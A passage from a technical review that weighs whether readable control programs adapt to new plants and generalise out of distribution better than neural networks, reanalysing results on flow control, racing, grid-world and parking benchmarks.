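In the cylinder task, the controller uses two jets on a cylinder to reduce its drag. The transfer raised the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow, from 100 to 250. The frozen controller scored −0.618, and the adapted one scored 0.243. The score is the reduction in drag minus a penalty for sideways force (lift), so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that drag increased.

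The agent changed the law's form as well as its constants. The original law estimates the lift from a weighted sum of velocity readings, of which the benchmark supplies 302, and responds to the estimate and its latest change. The adapted law uses the lift itself if the simulator reports it, and adds a term for the accumulated lift. This is the integral term of a PID controller, which the pendulum also needs in a steady wind. The transfer shows that a feedback law based on lift was a useful starting point, but not that the original form was sufficient.

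**Convection.** This is the clearest of the three examples of keeping a control law's form and retuning it. The controller adjusts twelve heaters under a layer of fluid to reduce the heat that the fluid's circulation carries upward. It compares the temperature above each heater with the average and turns the heater down where the fluid is warmer. The transfer raised the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the circulation, from 80,000 to 400,000. The frozen version scored 0.497 and the adapted one scored 0.694, about 40% more. The published versions differ in only one constant, which sets how much of each new command is applied. The original applies the new command in full, while the adapted one mixes 70% of it with 30% of the previous command.

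**The falling film.** This transfer doubled the number of jets from five to ten. The agent kept the four features and changed four constants:

| Constant | 5 jets | 10 jets |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (steps) | 11 | 8 |
| Gain | 0.3475 | 0.28 |
| Share of the previous command kept | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Factor from one jet to the next | 0.95 | 1.03 |

The changes to the smoothing and the explicit delay nearly cancel, because smoothing also delays a command, by an average of 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 steps in the original law and 0.90/0.10 = 9 steps in the adapted one. With the explicit delay added, the total is about 16 steps for the original and 17 for the adapted law, which would make sense if the waves still take about as long to reach the jets. It is harder to explain why the response weakens from the first jet to the last with five jets but strengthens with ten, where it is about 30% higher at the last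 jet than at the first.

The adapted controller overtook the best neural policy after about 500 episodes, or up to 200,000 simulator steps at 400 steps per full episode. The code changes were small, but finding them took a substantial search.

### How much did the old controller help?

The frozen cylinder controller performed badly, so its success after adaptation depended on the new search. The search record also gave the agent a list of ideas that had already failed. To separate these effects, the researchers could have run one search from scratch on each new plant and another that started with the old code but without the record. They report neither, so the gain from reusing the law itself is unknown.

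They did not fine-tune a neural policy on the same transfers either. In the nearest comparison, Becktepe and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the two harder FluidGym problems. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, while TD-MPC also learns a model of the flow and plans with it.

| Controller | Cylinder, Reynolds number 250 | Convection, Rayleigh number 400,000 | Source |
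|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit law, frozen | −0.618 | 0.497 | Garnier and colleagues |
| Explicit law, adapted | 0.243 | 0.694 | Garnier and colleagues |
| Network, PPO | 0.274 | 0.138 | Becktepe and colleagues |
| Network, SAC | 0.426 | 0.790 | Becktepe and colleagues |
| Network, TD-MPC | 0.405 | 1.070 | Becktepe and colleagues |
| Classical two-term law | Not tested | 0.061 | Becktepe and colleagues |

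Both adapted laws scored below the SAC and TD-MPC networks. Small differences between scores from the two sources mean little, since SAC scored 0.0005 on the easier cylinder problem in one source and 0.051 in the other. The gap between the adapted law and the networks for the cylinder is much larger than that difference.

The convection results are more favourable to the explicit law. Even with its constants frozen, it scored well above the PPO network trained for that exact problem. The classical law in the last row is just as readable but did far worse. It responds to vertical velocity instead of temperature, and with the same two gains its score fell from 0.838 at the lower Rayleigh number to 0.061 at the higher one. Input and form seem to have mattered more here than readability.

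### Fine-tuning a network

Neural networks can also start from an earlier solution through fine-tuning, which continues training on the new plant from the old network's weights. Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025), in *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, fine-tuned neural flow controllers for higher Reynolds numbers, from 200 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 3,900. The fine-tuned networks reached their best performance in about half as many episodes as networks trained from scratch, and they reduced drag as much or more. Fine-tuning also helped when the researchers replaced a round cylinder with a square one, and when they moved from two dimensions to three.

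Performance without retraining varied in these experiments too, and fine-tuning helped even networks that had done poorly without it. The explicit cylinder law showed the same pattern, so adapting successfully after a poor start is not evidence that readability helps transfer. Lagemann and colleagues conclude that their networks learned relationships that hold across scales, but faster training is weak evidence for that. A network might also train faster simply because it had already learned to avoid extreme commands.

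An earlier experiment, *Applying deep reinforcement learning to active flow control in turbulent conditions* (2020), started training at a Reynolds number of 1,000 from a network trained at 100. The resulting controllers kept the average lift closer to zero than those trained from scratch. An engineer may be able to avoid a transfer by training one network across several conditions. In *Robust active flow control over a range of Reynolds numbers*, Tang, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained one network at Reynolds numbers of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and it reduced drag at every other value they tried between 60 and 400.

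Reusing a control law's form can fail, for networks and formulas alike, when the new flow needs a different strategy. *Deep reinforcement learning for flow control exploits different physics* (2022) reports that the best strategy for reducing a cylinder's drag changes considerably as the Reynolds number rises, and that a network trained at 100 failed to reduce drag at 2,000. Retuning a formula's constants will not find the new strategy. Fine-tuning can in principle change a network's strategy without anyone choosing a new form, though it may also get stuck near the old strategy.

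A readable law makes the adaptation easier to review. An engineer can compare the two falling-film controllers, see that four constants changed and ask why one of them reversed the pattern across the jets. Fine-tuning a network can change every weight, and a reader would learn little from a list of those changes. However, changing even one constant in a readable law can make the controller fail. Lowering the pendulum's k1 from 15 to 9, for example, makes the pendulum fall. Any proof or test that depends on the constants therefore has to be repeated after retuning.

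### Separating the form from the constants

The cylinder transfer is hard to interpret because the agent could change everything at once. Some newer methods choose a controller's structure and fit its constants separately. Bosio and Mueller suggested in 2024 that a language model should write only the structure and leave the constants to a numerical optimiser. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) does this with an outer search that changes the program's structure and a nested inner search that fits its gains, weights and thresholds. The paper's rationale is that language models handle decimal numbers poorly, while a small error in a constant can make a closed loop unstable.

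*Code to Control* (2026) divides the work similarly for problems with continuous commands. A language model chooses the features that the controller calculates from its measurements. An optimiser then adjusts the weights on those features to raise the measured reward, without changing the features.

On a new plant, an engineer could keep a control law's form and search only for new constants. Researchers could compare the result with a neural network fine-tuned using the same number of simulator steps. They could also tell when the old form fails on the new plant, because no constants would make it work well.

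### Evidence from hardware

Garnier and colleagues made all three of their transfers in simulation. Jagtap wrote in October 2026 that most demonstrations of learned flow control are still idealised, low-speed simulations. But researchers have tested parts of the idea on physical systems.

One of the oldest examples is a laboratory flow over a step, where fluid separates and circulates behind the drop. In *Closed-loop separation control using machine learning*, Gautier, Aider and colleagues (2014) used an evolutionary search to find an explicit law for controlling a jet at a Reynolds number of 1,350. *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015) reports that the law shrank the circulating region by 58%. At Reynolds numbers of 900 and 1,800, the law still shrank the region by more than 50%, while pulsing the jet at a fixed rhythm shrank it by less than 10% outside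 the conditions it was designed for. The comparison shows the value of feedback, which a network could also provide. The neural controller in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) trained in a wind tunnel at 15 and 17 metres per second and reduced drag at speeds from 6 to 36 metres per second. It received the Reynolds number during training, so it could adjust to the speed.

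*HuGo* (2026) describes revising readable code after moving it from simulation to a real humanoid robot. The program that transferred worst, which a language model wrote for walking to a button and pressing it, succeeded in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% on the robot. The model's analysis of the failed runs showed that the robot reached the right place but didn't extend its hand far enough. Three rounds of revision raised the success rate to 50%, 60% and then 90%. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the step from 50% to 60% is one extra success. The researchers also picked the worst case, which had the most room to improve.

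In *LITHE* (2026), an agent estimated the physical properties of a real one-joint arm and added a term, m·g·l·sin(angle), to cancel the pull of gravity. The term is a good candidate for reuse because an engineer with a different arm could keep its form and measure m·g·l again. The experiment used only one arm, so it did not test this reuse. Its purpose was to show that software could replace a running controller without missing a deadline.

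*RESET* (2026) studies transfer between different robots. The second robot receives the first one's breakdown of the task, along with notes on physical pitfalls, and practises in the same simulated world before running its program on hardware. It reuses the pieces of the first robot's code that suit its own arms and hands, and writes new code for the rest. Much of what transfers is therefore knowledge of the task, and the second robot's control laws may differ in form from the first's.

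## Do readable policies generalise better because they are readable?

Engineers and coding agents revised most of the controllers in the previous section for each new plant. Some advocates of readable policies make the stronger claim that such policies often keep working in out-of-distribution conditions without changes.

The usual argument is that a short program is too small to memorise its training conditions. The racing program that Verma and colleagues published in 2018 contains six different constants, while the network it imitates has three layers of 600 units, or more than 700,000 weights if those layers are fully connected. Such a network could in principle learn a separate response to every bend in its training track. Six constants can't store that much detail, so a program that gets round the track has to follow a more general rule, such as adding throttle when the engine is below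 a target speed. That rule should also work on other tracks.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, state the claim more precisely for tasks that repeat a simple behaviour. For a learned policy to generalise, the allowed policies must include one that works in every environment, and the learner must be able to find it from limited data. They argue that small state machines, which switch between a few simple modes of control, meet both conditions. They also say that this no longer holds for tasks that need many modes, because the number of possible structures then grows exponentially.

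Both arguments depend on a policy's size and structure, not on whether anyone can read it. If someone replaced the sensor names in the racing program with random strings, nobody could say what the program does, but the car would drive exactly as before. Readability can therefore affect a frozen policy only indirectly. The restrictions that keep a policy readable may help it generalise, or a person may read the policy and correct it before it runs, as researchers did when they replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in the *Pong* program. The experiments below used unedited policies, so they test only the effect of the restrictions. Researchers can impose many of the same restrictions on a network.

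### The original evidence

The first results came from TORCS, the Open Racing Car Simulator. Verma and colleagues trained a network on each of two tracks, derived a program from each network, and tested each network and its program on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The programs finished all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all of them. The networks had been faster on the training tracks, with laps of 54 seconds against the programs' 62 on the easier track and 110 against 159 on the harder one.

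The programs also performed better with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings, on which the programs depend heavily. At a 50% blocking rate on the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

However, Verma and colleagues gave the search a human-designed template that combines PID laws. Without it, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. Part of what transferred may therefore be engineering knowledge that the network never received.

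In 2019, Verma and colleagues ran a larger test of PROPEL, a method that produces racing programs. They trained programs and networks on each of five tracks, with 25 training runs per track that differed only in their random seed. They then tested each policy on the other four tracks, which gave 20 pairs of training and test tracks. At least half of the programs finished the test track in 10 pairs, compared with two pairs for the networks. Verma and colleagues still thought the programs' generalisation left much room for improvement.

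The 10-to-2 result overstates the difference in transfer. In eight of the 20 pairs, most of the networks had failed to learn the training track. In the other 12 pairs, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two.

Trivedi and colleagues reported a similar gap in Karel, the grid world in which their LEAPS programs control a robot. They trained policies on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares and ran them on 100×100 grids. LEAPS programs kept a perfect score of 1.00 for climbing stairs and for escaping a maze, while no other method scored above 0.10 on either task. One of those methods, a VIPER decision tree, is readable but has no loops, and its maze score fell from 0.69 to 0.10. The form of the program evidently mattered more here than readability.

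Inala and colleagues' main example is a car leaving a tight parking space. Their state machine drives forward and left until the car in front is within 0.31 units, then backward and right until the car behind is within 0.33, and repeats this until it can pull out and straighten up. A tighter space needs more repetitions of the same rules. They report that their state machines generalised beyond the training conditions and that standard neural policies did not.

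### Slower driving

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, returned to all three domains and asked whether networks had failed for reasons unrelated to their form. In TORCS, the networks had learned to drive fast on tracks that allowed it, and the researchers suspected that this made them too fast for sharper bends on other tracks.

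They tested this by changing one number, β, in the reward. At each step, the reward for a car moving forward is

speed × (β·cos(angle) − |sin(angle)| − |offset|),

where the angle is between the car and the track, and the offset is the distance from the centre line, on a scale that puts the edge of the track at 1. For a car pointing straight along the track, the bracket is β − |offset|. With the original β of 1, going faster increases the reward anywhere on the track. With the cautious value of 0.5, going faster reduces the reward once the car is more than halfway to the edge, so training favours slowing down when the car drifts wide.

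The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column shows how many cautious networks finished each track. For the new tracks, it includes only networks that had learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
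| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Among the networks that had learned their training track, 69% to 100% finished each new track, which shows that networks can generalise in TORCS. But most training runs failed to learn even the training track, so only 27% to 33% of all runs produced a network that could finish a given new track. An engineer can discard the failed runs after a test on the training track, so they mainly increase the number of runs needed.

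The samples are also small. If the true success rate were only 47%, four successes out of four would still happen about 5% of the time. The programs' perfect record comes from three seeds, and a true success rate of 37% would produce it about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues use Verma and colleagues' 2018 results for both the program and the original reward. They report no new runs with β at 1, so other differences in training, such as their small penalty on large weights, may have contributed.

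Slower driving doesn't fully explain the programs' success either. On G-Track-1, the program was only 13% slower than the original network and finished both new tracks. The cautious networks were more than 40% slower than the original, yet 23% of them failed on one new track and 31% on the other. The program's few inputs or its PID template may explain the rest. Rajabpour and colleagues didn't repeat the blocked-sensor test, so their results don't challenge the programs' large advantage there.

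### Weaker optimisation

Rajabpour and colleagues offer a broader explanation. A network usually gets more reward than a program on the training track, possibly because it specialises in that track. They conjecture that Verma and colleagues' programs would also stop generalising if the search found versions with higher reward. If so, the programs generalise partly because the search optimises them poorly.

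They did not test this, but some of the 2019 results are consistent with it. PROPEL can produce decision trees as well as PID programs. The trees were faster than the programs on all five training tracks, but Verma and colleagues report that they generalised less well than the programs, though still better than networks. PROPEL starts from a hand-written PID controller, which took 313 seconds to lap the easiest track, about four times as long as the network, but did not crash on any of the five tracks. Most programs trained on either of the two easiest tracks crashed on all three harder tracks, as did most networks.

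These comparisons don't isolate the effect of optimisation, because trees and PID programs also differ in form. A direct test would compare several programs of the same form but different speeds, and check whether the faster ones crash more often on new tracks.

### Fewer inputs

In Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed what the network could observe. One of the original networks received the whole grid. A LEAPS program can check only whether the squares ahead of the robot and to its left and right are clear, and whether there is a marker on the robot's own square. The new network was small and fully connected, and it received the same observations plus the robot's last action.

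The last action helps the network when perceptions are ambiguous. For example, a robot going up a staircase can receive the same readings as one going down. Trivedi and colleagues had instead used a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory of earlier steps. Recurrent networks are harder to train, and theirs had failed to learn the stairs even on the small grid.

Each cell in the table gives the average score on the small training grid and then on the 100×100 grid.

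| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, local inputs | Small network, local inputs and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
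| Harvest every square | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched the program on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the next two. On the harvesting task, both did very poorly on the large grid. The step limit may explain part of that drop, since the test allowed 10,000 steps on a grid of about 10,000 squares. If moving to a square and picking up its marker each take a step, even a perfect policy could harvest only about half the grid, though that is still far above the observed 0.04.

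The whole-grid network can't accept a larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the 100×100 grid. Its zeros mean it failed to learn, so they are not evidence about transfer.

Local inputs make the change of scale much less severe. The four yes-or-no perceptions have 16 combinations, and the robot has five actions, so after the first step the small network can receive at most 80 different inputs. Most of these can occur on a small grid. A 100×100 grid makes the run longer and changes the order of the inputs, but produces few new ones.

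An engineer could also print the network's preferred action for each of those 80 inputs and read the whole policy as a table. The restriction that helped the network generalise also made it fairly easy to inspect. A study comparing readable and opaque policies could therefore find that readability correlates with better generalisation, even if the small number of inputs caused both.

Theory supports the idea that compact inputs help policies generalise. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a model in which a policy can carry over to larger versions of a task. It also notes that some new tasks are too different for any learner to generalise to. For example, an agent that has learned long division may have learned nothing useful for navigation.

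Equal inputs were not enough in Karel, though, because the recurrent network had the same perceptions as the program and still did badly. Rajabpour and colleagues also tuned their network by searching a grid of 216 combinations of settings, but took the program's scores from the original paper. Similar tuning might have improved LEAPS. The network's success did not depend on one lucky combination, however, since four others also transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks.

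### A narrow parking space

For the parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on spaces 12.0 to 13.5 units long, then tested each on 100 starting positions in spaces 11.0 to 12.0 units long.

| Policy | Training cases solved | Test cases solved | Policies that solved every training case | Policies that solved every test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
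| Network | 86% | 18% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines and the networks have about the same average test score. The state machines' scores fell much less from training to testing, but their training scores were lower. Rajabpour and colleagues give the state machines a slight edge because two of them solved every test case and no network did. That difference could easily be chance. If networks had the same 2-in-30 success rate, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 networks solved every case.

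The parking task had no reward suitable for reinforcement learning, so the researchers wrote one. It penalises the car's distance from the exit at every step, which may discourage the reversing needed in a tight space. A better reward might help the network here, as it did in TORCS. But Rajabpour and colleagues tried several learning methods and many settings and could not find a network that reliably generalised. Their reanalysis weakens the original claim least in the parking domain.

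### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues argue in favour of programs. They think the common benchmarks are too easy to show what programs can do, because a small network can express a good solution to each. They propose tasks that require data structures networks have trouble learning, such as a stack, which returns the newest item first, or a queue, which returns the oldest first.

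Their example is a maze with corridors two squares wide. In an ordinary Karel maze, a robot can get out by following the wall on its right, which needs almost no memory. In the wider maze that rule can fail, and the robot must keep track of the squares it has already explored to find the shortest route. Breadth-first search does this with a queue, examining every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

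FunSearch is a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, which scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training mazes and the 100×100 test mazes. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the training mazes and 0.11 on the test mazes.

However, this comparison has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. The program could read the positions of the goal and every wall, and it planned the whole route before the robot moved. The network received only local perceptions and its last action. The language model had also almost certainly seen breadth-first search many times in its training data, while the network had to learn from a reward that it rarely received. The program's result comes from a single run. The experiment shows that program search can find an algorithm that works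 at any scale, but it does not show that a network with the same map would fail.

A neural network may also be able to use a data structure. Inala and colleagues note that specialised networks have generalised similarly on tasks such as manipulating lists, although it isn't obvious how to apply those designs to control.

The researchers behind the original results do not appear to have published a reply. Rajabpour and colleagues have shifted their position somewhat. In a 2026 version of their paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, they conclude that networks can match or exceed programs on the three benchmarks. Instead of choosing between programs and networks, they now set two conditions for generalisation. The chosen form must be able to express a solution that generalises, and the training method must be able to find it. These conditions are close to those Inala and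 colleagues gave in 2020, but they apply to any kind of policy, and neither involves readability.

Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single neural policy to race 100 unseen vehicles in the simulator *Gran Turismo 7*. The policy receives no explicit description of the new conditions and has to adapt from its own recent experience. This is further evidence that networks can generalise in racing, though to new cars rather than new tracks. The study did not include a readable policy for comparison.

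### Designing a transfer test

To find out whether readable policies transfer better, researchers would need to hold constant what varied in these experiments. The program and the network should receive the same measurements and record of past steps, and the network should have any map the program can read. Testing each form with few inputs and with many would also help, because the four results would show how much of any advantage comes from the inputs and how much from the form.

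A comparison with equal information must also account for what the designers know before training. The program search in *EliteTable* (2026) receives task documentation in its prompts. For a simulated walking robot, this includes the order of the sensors and motors and the details of the reward. The finished program has no access to the reward as it runs, but the search has already used the description. A network trained only by trial and error starts without this information. Researchers could narrow the gap by using the same documentation to choose the network's inputs, or by training the network as a correction to the hand-written controller that the program search starts from.

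The program and the network should train on the same reward, but one may still be much faster or more cautious than the other. To account for this, researchers could save policies at several stages of training and compare programs and networks with similar lap times. They should also give both methods the same number of simulator steps and tuning attempts, and report every run. In TORCS, reporting that "4 of 4 networks finished" leaves out the 11 of 15 training runs that didn't produce a network that could finish.

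Jagtap asks researchers to state what changed and over what range, since a policy can cope with one kind of change and fail with another. For flow control, Jagtap separates changes in operating conditions, in geometry, in the type of flow, and from simulation to experiment. Racing needs similar distinctions, because finishing four new tracks does not show that a program can handle a new car, a wet road or a blocked sensor.

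Jagtap also recommends reporting performance without retraining separately from performance after a little retraining. Either score alone would be misleading for the cylinder controller in the previous section, which did badly without retraining but much better after it. Reports should also include the training score, because a policy can lose nothing in transfer and still perform poorly. The LEAPS program for visiting four corners scored only 0.45 on both the training grid and the larger one.

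Some trials should take place close to the point where control fails. Suppose an engineer tests two pendulum control laws, one with k1 = 15 and one with k1 = 30, by increasing the mass from 1 kg to 1.2 kg and releasing the pendulum from a very small tilt. Both laws keep it upright, so they look equally general. At 1.6 kg, the first law fails, because it works only up to about 1.53 kg, while the second still works. For high-speed flows, Jagtap suggests testing near the onset of flutter or unstart, where a failure would be most serious.

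Even with all these controls, such a test would compare short programs with networks and would provide little evidence about readability. Testing the effect of readability requires human participants. Researchers could give one group of engineers the readable program and another group the same program with meaningless variable names, let both groups edit their copies before the transfer, and then run the edited policies on the new plant. The two versions would behave identically before editing, so a consistent advantage for the first group would come from being able to understand the program. Trivedi and colleagues' editing experiment came closest, but it measured improvement only on the original tasks.
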